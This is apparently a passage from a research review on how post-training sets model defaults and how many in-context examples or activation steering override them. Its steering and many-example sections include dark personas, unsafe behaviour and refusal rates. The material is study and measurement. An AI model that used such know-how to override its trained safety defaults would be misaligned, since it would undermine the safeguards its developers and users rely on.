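Applying Spectrum Tuning to the finished tuned models removed nearly all of the excess loss and left accuracy slightly above that of the standard version. Fewer than 40,000 training texts were enough to reverse the effect of post-training on the models' predictions, so it is unlikely that tuning had destroyed their ability to learn about a person from examples.

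The last two rows weaken the case for the method. Training on questions about science, reading and common sense, in the same layout, brought the loss almost as low as training on data about people. So did training that counted only the first answer, which gives no practice in learning from examples. Much of the gain over base models probably comes from learning the layout and which answers are allowed. Base Qwen's results also support this explanation. It got most of the yes-or-no number judgements right, yet its loss was no better than that of an even guess, which suggests it put some of its probability on text that was neither answer.

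The full recipe did help more with other goals, such as generating many different valid answers. A later run with smaller batches, and so more updates to the weights, raised accuracy on the World Values Survey to about 45% for all three models, 2.6 to 4.1 points above their base versions. The smaller batches gave higher accuracy on average across tasks, but also a somewhat higher loss.

But a Spectrum-tuned model is a poor assistant. On a test of following precise instructions, finished Gemma scored 81% and the Spectrum-tuned version scored 41%. The shop owner might get better imitations of the six short replies from such a model, but worse results when asking it to do something without giving examples.

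*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) later addressed the same problem with Chiron, a model that predicts a person's missing answers from the rest of their record. Chiron was more accurate than the models it was compared with, both for new people and in four areas of behaviour left out of its training on prediction, including a personality test and an inventory of job interests. This is better evidence than Spectrum Tuning provides that training a model to predict people carries over to new questions, though it also requires changing the weights.

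### Predicting a person and predicting a group

A model can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the group they belong to. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement and the model knows nothing else about each person, its most accurate guess for each person is "agree", which makes the group look unanimous. Jackson and Mei (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, found that accuracy about individuals and accuracy about groups don't always go together. General-purpose models tended to understate how varied people's answers are, while models trained on behavioural data often predicted individuals less accurately.

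Most evidence on groups comes from prompts that describe the group and give no examples. Sorensen and colleagues asked models questions and measured how far the probabilities they gave each answer were from the real distribution of answers. Tuned models were further off than their base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets of group behaviour, reports a trade-off between standard post-training and reproducing a range of opinions.

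These results measure defaults, and examples might still override a default that misrepresents a group. One task in Spectrum Suite tests this by giving the model up to eight examples, each showing the distribution of a country's answers to a survey question. Tuning raised the loss on the next distribution from 14.4 to 21.5 for Gemma and from 14.4 to 20.9 for Qwen, but only from 14.7 to 15.6 for Llama. The examples evidently didn't close the gap between the tuned and untuned versions of Gemma and Qwen, although part of that gap may reflect the tuned models' excess confidence about wording, as with other free text.

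### Copying a person's writing style

The shop owner wants a style, which is harder to score than a survey answer. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a new text, and asked for the text in that person's style. They did this for 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, blogs and forum posts. A program trained on the writers' real texts then tried to identify the author. The figures show how often its top five guesses included the right person, for text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and for the person's own text.

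| Type of text | Model, no samples | Model, five samples | The person's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |

Five samples of a person's writing clearly moved the model away from its usual style, most of all for emails. Scores for news were high mostly because the program could identify journalists by their subjects, even when the model had seen none of their writing. For blogs and forum posts, the model stayed much closer to its default style than to the person's.

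Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference to any of the measures. For emails, choosing samples on the same subject as the new text lowered identification from 69% to 36% on average across three models, perhaps because samples on one subject show less of how a person writes. Wang and colleagues did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model, so the generic style that remained could come from pretraining, any stage of tuning, or the difficulty of the task.

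Newer models have the same difficulty. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 product reviewers. The reviewers were chosen for their very consistent style, which should have made the task easier. A separate program measured the distance in style between each generated review and the person's real ones. An imitation counted as successful if that distance was below the threshold that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

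Most of the models rarely matched the style of the people they were supposed to imitate, and their reviews resembled one another more than they resembled those people's reviews. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied whole sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than people repeat themselves across reviews. A style score can't distinguish such copying from real imitation, so a test of whether examples have changed a model's style also needs to check for reused text.

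Gupta and Ishihara found that the models imitated people better when their writing samples were more alike, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. That is mildly encouraging for the shop owner, whose six replies all share one obvious feature. Keeping replies under ten words is also much simpler than imitating a person's whole way of writing, so failures at impersonation are weak evidence that examples can't shorten a model's answers.

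## A model in which defaults are prior odds and examples are evidence

The number of short replies the shop owner needs depends on how strong the model's default is and how much each example counts against it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, combines these two quantities in a sum. Bigelow and colleagues used this sum to derive a formula for the number of examples at which a demonstrated behaviour overtakes a default, and tested it on tuned models with the persona statements described earlier.

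### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Suppose that only two behaviours compete: $c$, which the examples demonstrate, and $c'$, the default. Before seeing any examples, the model gives them probabilities $p(c)$ and $p(c')$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each behaviour after a prompt $x$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(c' \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}{p(x)}$$

Dividing one by the other removes $p(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

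$$\ln \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour after the model has read the examples. The first term on the right, which Bigelow and colleagues call $b$, is the log prior odds. It is negative when the default is more likely. The last term is the evidence, which is positive when the examples are more probable under the demonstrated behaviour than under the default.

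If the examples are independent, each one adds a separate amount to the log-odds. Suppose that 90% of a terse writer's replies are under ten words, compared with 30% of a long-winded writer's. A short reply is then three times as probable from the terse writer, so it adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. If $b$ is −3.41, as in the worked case of preference tuning, three short replies bring the total to −0.11. A fourth makes short replies the more likely behaviour.

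Real models don't accumulate evidence at a constant rate. Earlier studies of long prompts found that additional examples improve predictions by less and less, roughly following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the $n$th example adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding up $N$ examples gives approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

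where $A$ is a constant and $\gamma$ stands for $A/(1-\alpha)$. The log-odds after $N$ examples, and the probability $p$ of the demonstrated behaviour, are then

$$L(N) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L(N)}}$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives the examples more weight, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the amount added by each successive example shrink faster. If $\alpha$ is 0, every example adds the same amount, as with the two writers.

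Bayes' rule explains why the formula adds the prior and the evidence, but it doesn't explain the discount $\alpha$, which is included to match how models behave. The formula also sets the probability of the demonstrated answer equal to the probability of the behaviour, so a model that assigned probability 1 to answering as a narcissist would give the narcissist's answer every time.

### The crossing point

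The demonstrated behaviour becomes as likely as the default when the log-odds reach zero. Setting $L(N)$ to zero gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -b$, so the crossing point is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This applies only when $b$ is negative, since otherwise the model has no default to overcome. For illustration, take $\gamma$ as 1 and $\alpha$ as 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of the number of examples. The table gives the probability of the demonstrated behaviour for two defaults:

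| Examples | Evidence | Weaker default ($b = -4$) | Stronger default ($b = -8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 8 | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 144 | 12 | 99.97% | 98% |

With the weaker default, the demonstrated behaviour reaches even odds (the crossing point) at 16 examples and 98% at 64. With the stronger default, it reaches them at 64 and 144. Doubling $b$ thus quadruples the crossing point. With no discount, the crossing point would only double, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 it would be 16 times as high. A moderate difference between two defaults can therefore determine whether enough examples fit in a prompt. With the values in the table, the shift of 3 from preference tuning would move the shop owner's crossing point from the first example to the twelfth.

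The strength of the examples matters just as much, because doubling $\gamma$ divides the crossing point by four. The shop owner can't change $b$ by choosing different examples, but replies that a long-winded writer would almost never produce should be stronger evidence than replies that are only slightly short.

Someone who can measure the model's probabilities can work out $b$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Suppose the demonstrated answer has a probability of 1.8% with no examples, 12% with four and 50% with 16. The log-odds are −4, −2 and 0, so $b$ is −4 and the evidence is 2 after four examples and 4 after 16. Four times as many examples gave twice the evidence, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. But with this $\alpha$, overestimating the ratio of $-b$ to $\gamma$ by 10% makes the predicted crossing point 21% too high.

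### Why behaviour changes abruptly

Evidence that builds up smoothly can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. With the stronger default, the first 16 examples raise the log-odds by 4, half the increase needed for even odds, but the probability of the demonstrated behaviour rises only to 1.8%. Going from 36 to 100 examples also adds 4 to the log-odds, but raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

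The difference comes from converting log-odds into probability. A small increase in log-odds raises the probability by $p(1-p)$ times that increase. This factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.018 when the probability is 1.8%, so the same evidence changes the probability about 14 times as much at even odds. The factor becomes small again near 100%, and behaviour levels off.

Stronger defaults also give way over a smaller proportional increase in the number of examples. In the table, raising the demonstrated behaviour from 12% to 88% means multiplying the number of examples by nine for the weaker default, but by less than three for the stronger one. A tester who tried 32 examples and then 128 against the stronger default would see the demonstrated behaviour rise from 9% to 96%.

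### Changing the prior without changing the examples

A good test of the formula has to change $b$ while keeping the examples the same. Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each persona, they averaged the activations at one layer of the network for answers that fitted the persona and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They could then add the resulting direction to the model's activations at any strength $m$, with negative strengths pushing away from the persona.

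If the model represents the persona along this direction, steering should change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The formula becomes

$$L = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the model responds to steering. Adding the direction therefore acts like a change in $b$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. In its idealised model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, much as the ideal solution in preference tuning multiplies the probability of each answer.

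The main experiment covered three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each steering strength, Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. At each number, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They then fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to these averages separately for each model and persona.

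| Tuned model | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation for crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitting it to the rest and predicting the behaviour at the missing ones. They didn't hold out any numbers of examples, so every fit used results from prompts with up to 128 examples. The correlations show that the formula can fill in gaps between steering strengths, but they don't show that someone who had tested only 16 examples could predict what would happen at 64.

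High correlations are also easier to get here than they look. Much of the data lies near 0% or 100%, where any S-shaped curve with roughly the right midpoint would fit well. The correlation for crossing points is unaffected by errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every prediction were twice the observed value.

Steering towards a persona shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples, and steering away shifted it towards more. A single set of values for $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ described the results across steering strengths, as expected if priors and evidence add together. However, the personas differed in more than their priors. Narcissism had a later crossing point in Llama and also responded less to mild steering, which Bigelow and colleagues suggest may be because the examples carry a weaker signal of that trait.

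They also tested the formula in other settings. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needed only a few examples to adopt the personas, and the correlation was again 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science or music. It was 0.96 in the flipped-label test on financial news, which had three labels instead of two. The formula can therefore describe changes in what labels mean as well as changes of persona.

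Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same process in the activations of the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama. They worked out a typical internal state for each of three personas, gave the model up to 128 statements from one persona, and expressed the model's state as a mixture of these three states. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95 and the other two weights fell to almost zero, as expected if examples shift belief between competing personas. But the researchers had no exact Bayesian answer to compare these weights with, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

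### Limits of the formula

As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the evidence term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ grows without limit, so enough examples should overcome any default. This conflicts with the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw under flipped labels. The persona experiment was unlikely to reveal such a plateau, because it covered only behaviours that examples seemed likely to change.

The formula also describes averages. Suppose that half of all sets of examples override a default after 10 examples and the other half after 40. With 25 examples, the average probability of overriding the default would be about 50%, although hardly any single prompt would have a probability near that. The average curve would rise more gradually than the curve for each prompt, because the prompts change the model's behaviour at different points. $N^*$ is therefore only a rough guide for a user with one fixed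 set of examples.

Each persona question had two possible answers, and the formula compares one persona with everything else, but the shop owner's model can use many lengths and layouts. An example that is evidence against writing three paragraphs may not be evidence against writing two. The law of Arora and colleagues allows for more than two competing behaviours. The persona tests also measured the probability of answering "Yes" or "No", which may not predict how a model would write a longer text in character.

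Steering is also an imperfect substitute for a different default. With very strong steering, the models' answers moved towards 50% even after many examples, and in Phi-4-mini, a small tuned model, steering had no clear effect. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger, so steering along a single direction may shift several beliefs at once. The persona experiment also did not test whether preference tuning changes $b$ in the same way as steering.

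### Whether models really update by Bayes' rule

A formula based on Bayes' rule can fit a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't follow the rule. If examples are independent draws from one source, a Bayesian predictor gives the same answer whatever order they come in. Its predictions also have the martingale property, which means that if it generates further examples and is then given them as input, its prediction should stay the same on average, because those examples contain no new information.

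Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property by showing models 50 results from a biased coin and having them continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they added 25 results, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but departures became more common when they added 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property even in fairly short continuations. On the coin data, the tuned models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 base model, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

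They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests used artificial data, but *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers, and its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. The violation therefore looks temporary, but many users never include more than five or six examples, so their prompts may end before the probabilities settle.

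Models also give recent evidence too much weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed halfway from 75% to 25%. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general shape of the models' predictions, but a version in which each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it by a fixed factor below 1 matched them better. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 0.47 for its tuned version, equivalent to using about the last eight flips and about the last two. Gemma 2 2B also discounted old flips faster after tuning, whereas Mistral 7B discounted them more slowly.

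Gupta and colleagues nevertheless view the models' updating favourably. They attribute most of the errors to the models' poor priors, which all initially favoured heads. Forgetting also makes sense when a coin has changed. But if models forget at a constant rate when reading examples of a behaviour, the evidence must level off instead of growing with $N^{1-\alpha}$. A default that didn't fade along with the old examples could then persist however long the prompt was.

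Other errors are easier to reconcile with the formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that pretrained models change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models come closer to it. On coin flips, *BayesBench* (2026) finds that small models often stay too close to even odds, while larger ones often become overconfident. If a model consistently reacts too little or too much, the fitted value of $\gamma$ will be lower or higher. But the formula can't account for the order of the examples, whatever the value of $\gamma$, because it includes only their number.

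Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models don't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but argue for judging them by how much this worsens their predictions. They measured prediction loss in bits, where giving a coin flip 50/50 odds has a loss of 1 bit. After 256 results from a coin, Qwen2.5 7B's loss was 0.020 bits per flip higher than a Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 higher. On 1,200 exam questions with eight examples each, averaging the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions over 16 orders of the examples raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

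Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a model that marks each token's position in the text. When they trained small models without positional encoding on coin flips, the order of the flips no longer affected the predictions.

This reply works better for averages than for single prompts. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random sequences, so order effects would have largely cancelled out, but the shop owner has one prompt with the examples in one order. Near the crossing point, an order effect of 0.5 in log-odds would change the share of short replies from 50% to 62%. Results from coin flips and exam questions are also weak evidence about strong defaults, because the model has no strong habit to overcome in those tasks.

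Newer models can do much better when they work through the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities as evidence accumulated. Without written reasoning, the stated probabilities generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models that could run code came close to the correct answer, even in problems with no exact solution. However, the experiment measured only the probabilities that models reported on request. A model could correctly calculate that the shop owner wants short replies and still write three paragraphs.

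## Whether tuning changes only the prior odds or also the response to examples

Two hypotheses could explain why a tuned model resists examples that its base model follows. The prior-only hypothesis is that tuning lowered the prior odds of the demonstrated behaviour but did not change how the model responds to each example. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, this would change only $b$. The changed-response hypothesis is that tuning also changed how the model responds to each example, which would change $\gamma$ or $\alpha$.

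A test without examples can't show whether tuning changed only the prior odds or also the response to examples, but the number of examples needed to offset the default depends on which it was. In the earlier table, 16 examples brought the weaker default to even odds. If tuning had also halved $\gamma$, reaching even odds would have taken 64.

### Preference tuning as a constant shift

The mathematics of preference tuning favours the prior-only hypothesis, at least in the ideal case. RLHF and DPO ideally shift the log-odds between two answers by their reward gap divided by $\beta$. This applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt with examples in it is just another prompt. Let $L_{\text{ref}}(N)$ be the reference model's log-odds of a short reply over a long one after $N$ examples, $L_{\text{tuned}}(N)$ the same quantity after tuning, and $g$ the reward of the short reply minus that of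 the long one. If $g$ is the same however many examples the prompt contains, then

$$L_{\text{tuned}}(N) = L_{\text{ref}}(N) + \frac{g}{\beta}$$

The shift $g/\beta$ doesn't depend on $N$, so it cancels when we ask what one more example does:

$$L_{\text{tuned}}(N+1) - L_{\text{tuned}}(N) = L_{\text{ref}}(N+1) - L_{\text{ref}}(N)$$

For the shop owner, $g$ is −0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the shift is −3 at every $N$. An example that added 0.5 to the log-odds before tuning still adds 0.5 afterwards.

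The assumption about $g$ can easily fail, because judges and reward models read the whole prompt. A judge who sees six short replies from the same shop may well think the seventh should be short too. If the six examples bring the reward gap from −0.3 to 0, the shift shrinks from −3 to 0, which adds an average of 0.5 per example to the reference model's response. Preference tuning would then make the model more responsive to examples. A judge who penalises a behaviour more heavily when the prompt encourages it would have the opposite effect.

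The shift can also vary when the rewards are fixed, because "short reply" and "long reply" each cover many texts. Examples change how likely each text is within its group, and a few high-reward texts can determine how far tuning shifts the odds. In the earlier case where one long reply in ten had a high reward, tuning multiplied the odds of a long reply by about 15. If examples reduced those high-reward replies to one long reply in a hundred, tuning would multiply the odds by less than 2.

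Training may not reach the ideal solution on prompts that contain examples. The formula gives the best probabilities for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts. If few prompts in the preference data contain examples, the effect of tuning on such prompts depends on how the network generalises from the rest, which can't be predicted from the formula.

The argument also does not cover instruction tuning, which has no reward gap. Dierking and colleagues point out that, after supervised training, a model with no constraints on what it can learn would give each target answer a probability of 1, so there is no fixed shift. Even if the shift from preference tuning is perfectly constant, instruction tuning may already have changed how the model responds to examples.

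### A scaling law with separate terms

Arora and colleagues derived a law from Bayes' rule that describes how the probability of a demonstrated answer grows with the number of examples, $n$. For two competing behaviours, it can be written as

$$p(n) = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-, \qquad \ln\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\,\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

$\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated behaviour and its rival. $P^+$ is the probability of the demonstrated answer under the demonstrated behaviour, and $P^-$ is its probability under the rival. $K$ measures how efficiently the model uses examples. When $K$ is 2, each example counts twice. The weight $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the demonstrated behaviour after $n$ examples.

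The prior and the evidence are added together, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. But here later examples add as much evidence as earlier ones, and the probability of the answer levels off at $P^+$ instead of approaching 1. If tuning changes only the prior, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ should change while $K$, $P^+$ and $P^-$ stay the same.

The law also exposes a complication in the constant-shift argument. That argument concerns the odds of *answers*, while $\rho$ concerns the odds of *behaviours*. Return to the two writers, one who keeps 90% of replies short and one who keeps 30% short, and suppose that before tuning the model considers them equally likely. With $K$ at 1, each short reply in the prompt adds $\ln 3$ to the log-odds of the terse writer. Tuning could lower the log-odds of the terse writer by 3, or it could lower the log-odds of a short reply by 3 whoever the writer is.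 The table gives the probability that the next reply is short:

| Short replies in the prompt | Before tuning | Terse writer made less likely | Short replies made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% | 26% |
| 6 | 90% | 88% | 31% |
| No limit | 90% | 90% | 31% |

Enough examples restore the original behaviour if tuning made the terse writer less likely, but not if it made short replies themselves less likely. In the second case, each example still moves the log-odds of a short reply exactly as far as it did before tuning. However, the terse writer sends a long reply one time in ten, so the untuned model's log-odds stop rising at about 2.2, and a shift of −3 keeps the tuned model's log-odds below zero. Preference tuning can therefore leave the response to examples intact and still create a default that no number of examples reverses. This problem disappears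 if the demonstrated behaviour is so consistent that the untuned model becomes almost certain of it.

### Supervised training and DPO on artificial data

To see which terms tuning changes, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources in equal shares. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols. The trained models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. Each prompt joined many short sequences from one source, and each sequence served as an example. The researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the correct symbol at the end of each sequence. Models with one or two layers didn't learn from the examples, so the averages exclude them.

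Before any tuning, the law passed some useful checks. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five sources, as they should have been, and longer examples gave a higher $K$. Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, a test that the persona experiment lacked. The law's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three formulas not based on Bayes' rule. These errors are fractions of the average probability being predicted. When they fitted all four formulas to the whole curve, the errors were 0.027 or 0.028.

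For the supervised experiment, they trained the models further on text from just one of the five sources. The training objective was similar to that of instruction tuning, but there were no instructions. The amount of new text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pretraining data.

With smaller amounts of supervised training, mainly the prior changed. It shifted suddenly towards the favoured source once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. More training also lowered $P^+$ for the other four sources, so even a model that had correctly identified one of them from the examples gave that source's symbols less probability. The prior-only hypothesis therefore fits light supervised training but not heavy training.

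The order of these changes may be less clear in larger models. Arora and colleagues report that the probabilities under each source changed after about the same amount of training at every size, while the prior changed much more slowly in larger models. If so, the period in which only the prior changes should get shorter as models grow, so it is risky to assume that a full-sized assistant is still in that period.

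The DPO experiment started from the same pretrained models. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the favoured source and the rejected one from any of the other four. The amount of data ranged from 0.1% to 10% of the same five passes. The probabilities changed for all five sources, and even the favoured source's symbols became less likely. The DPO loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses more. Arora and colleagues conclude that DPO disturbed more of what the models had learned about the sources than supervised training did.

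DPO also made the law fit worse. Its average error was 0.028 before tuning, 0.070 across the supervised runs and 0.085 across the DPO runs, and the other three formulas got worse by similar amounts. If tuning had changed only the prior, the same law with a new $\rho^+$ should have fitted about as well as before, so the larger errors count against the prior-only hypothesis.

It is hard to judge how strongly this counts, because the reported error is divided by the average probability. When tuning makes most of the sources' symbols less likely, the divisor shrinks and the reported error rises, even if the fitted curve is no further from the data. In another set of runs, where models of every size trained for the same number of steps, errors after DPO reached the tens of thousands. Average probabilities very close to zero would explain this.

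Every DPO prompt in these experiments was a single start token, so the models had no preference data showing what to do after a series of examples. The constant-shift argument gives the weakest guarantee in this situation. A developer's preference data contain real questions and long conversations, some of which show a user's preferred style, and might have a different effect on how a model responds to examples.

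### Evidence from tuned Llama and OLMo models

Arora and colleagues also fitted their law to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included reasoning questions, personality questions and unsafe behaviour. Tuning had lowered the prior odds of the unsafe behaviour, but the fitted weight $w_n$ still approached its maximum given enough examples. They conclude that tuning made such behaviour less likely at the start but didn't make it harder to learn from examples.

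This is the most direct support for the prior-only hypothesis in a real model, but part of it follows from the law itself. The fitting procedure forces $P^+$ to be larger than $P^-$, so the weight must approach 1 as examples accumulate. The empirical finding is that it did so within the length of a prompt, which is good evidence that examples can overcome the lower prior, but weaker evidence that each example counts as much as it did before tuning.

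The interpretation also depends on the Bayesian law being the right one. On the finished Llama 3.1 8B, the law's error was 0.069, while the formulas not based on Bayes' rule had errors between 0.067 and 0.070. Arora and colleagues accept that they can't claim language models are Bayesian, because the other formulas fit equally well. If several formulas fit the data and only one has a term for the prior, the fit alone can't establish that the prior changed. As in other comparisons of these two models, any change could also have come from instruction tuning.

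Other tests of the same two Llama models suggest that tuning changed the response to examples. In the experiment by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, the tuned version discounted old coin flips faster than the untuned one. A coin has no strong default to overcome, so a lower prior is unlikely to explain this. Flipped labels also affected the tuned version slightly less in Krishna Kumar's test, though the gap is small enough that the choice of examples could explain it.

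Instruction tuning can also improve a model's response to examples. Flan-PaLM learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than PaLM did. Those labels had no prior meaning, so a shift in the prior can hardly explain the improvement.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a deliberate change of this kind. The researchers trained models to predict points on smooth random curves from earlier points, using either supervised training or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Both methods moved the models' errors closer to those of a standard statistical predictor, whatever the number of examples. But after supervised training, the models tended to fit very jagged curves worse than the base model did. Post-training can evidently alter how a model learns from examples, though these models were trained specifically to do that. One could also describe the result as a stronger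 prior for smooth curves. The distinction between prior and response is less clear when a model is learning what to expect from examples.

The closest evidence on preference tuning itself comes from *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026). Dai and Patel compared checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that unrelated benign examples affected refusals after instruction tuning but no longer did after DPO. If DPO only shifted the prior log-odds by a constant, the examples would still have the same effect in log-odds, so the result favours the hypothesis that tuning also changes the response to examples, provided the effect really vanished. It may only seem to have vanished, because a large shift can push the refusal rate so close to 0% or 100% that the same change in log-odds barely changes the rate. The lost steerability that Dierking and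 colleagues measured is ambiguous for the same reason.

### Giving a base model the tuned default

If tuning mainly raises the odds of behaviour that a base model already has, examples of that behaviour in the prompt should also be able to raise those odds. A base model with the right prompt would then answer much like its tuned version.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked at where base and tuned models differ. They had the tuned Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Tokens outside its top three mostly related to style and safety, such as greetings, "However" and the beginnings of refusals.

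These figures make the models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already started. Lin and colleagues found that the largest differences came early in an answer, and that untuned models could give a good answer after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". A base model might never write that opening on its own. A small share of tokens can also determine the whole answer. The shop owner's problem could depend on a single position, where the model either ends its reply after one sentence or continues for three paragraphs.

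They then tried to make base models write in the tuned style with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contained general rules for a helpful assistant and three questions with carefully written answers. Two of the answers opened warmly, went through their points in detail and ended with a friendly summary, while the third politely declined a harmful request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

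The base Llama 2 7B model averaged 2.90 without examples and 4.33 with the prompt, close to the 4.47 of the version tuned with instruction tuning and RLHF. For Llama 2 70B, the prompted base model scored 4.74 and the tuned model 4.67. For Mistral 7B, the prompted base model scored 4.63 and an instruction-tuned version 4.44.

Answer length also followed the examples. The base model, Llama 2 7B, wrote 162 words on average without examples, 87 with three plain examples and 200 with the three carefully written ones. The tuned model wrote 247. Since examples could make the base model's answers either shorter or longer, it might well have copied the shop owner's short replies.

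The examples seem to have mattered more than the written rules. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested each combination of the prompt's rules, examples and layout on Llama 2 base models of three sizes. Every combination with the examples beat every combination without them. Even the 7-billion-parameter model's worst score with examples (4.19) was higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's best score without them (3.81).

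### Where the examples stop helping

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results for the same prompt on a harder test, MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench item is a question and a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. The tuned models in the table are the developers' own releases, so they include whatever post-training each developer chose.

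| Model | First question, base with examples | First question, tuned | Follow-up, base with examples | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first question, the prompted base model won only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, and lost with all the newer models. The follow-up scores were worse throughout, probably because the prompt contained no follow-up questions. Adding a second turn to each of the three examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

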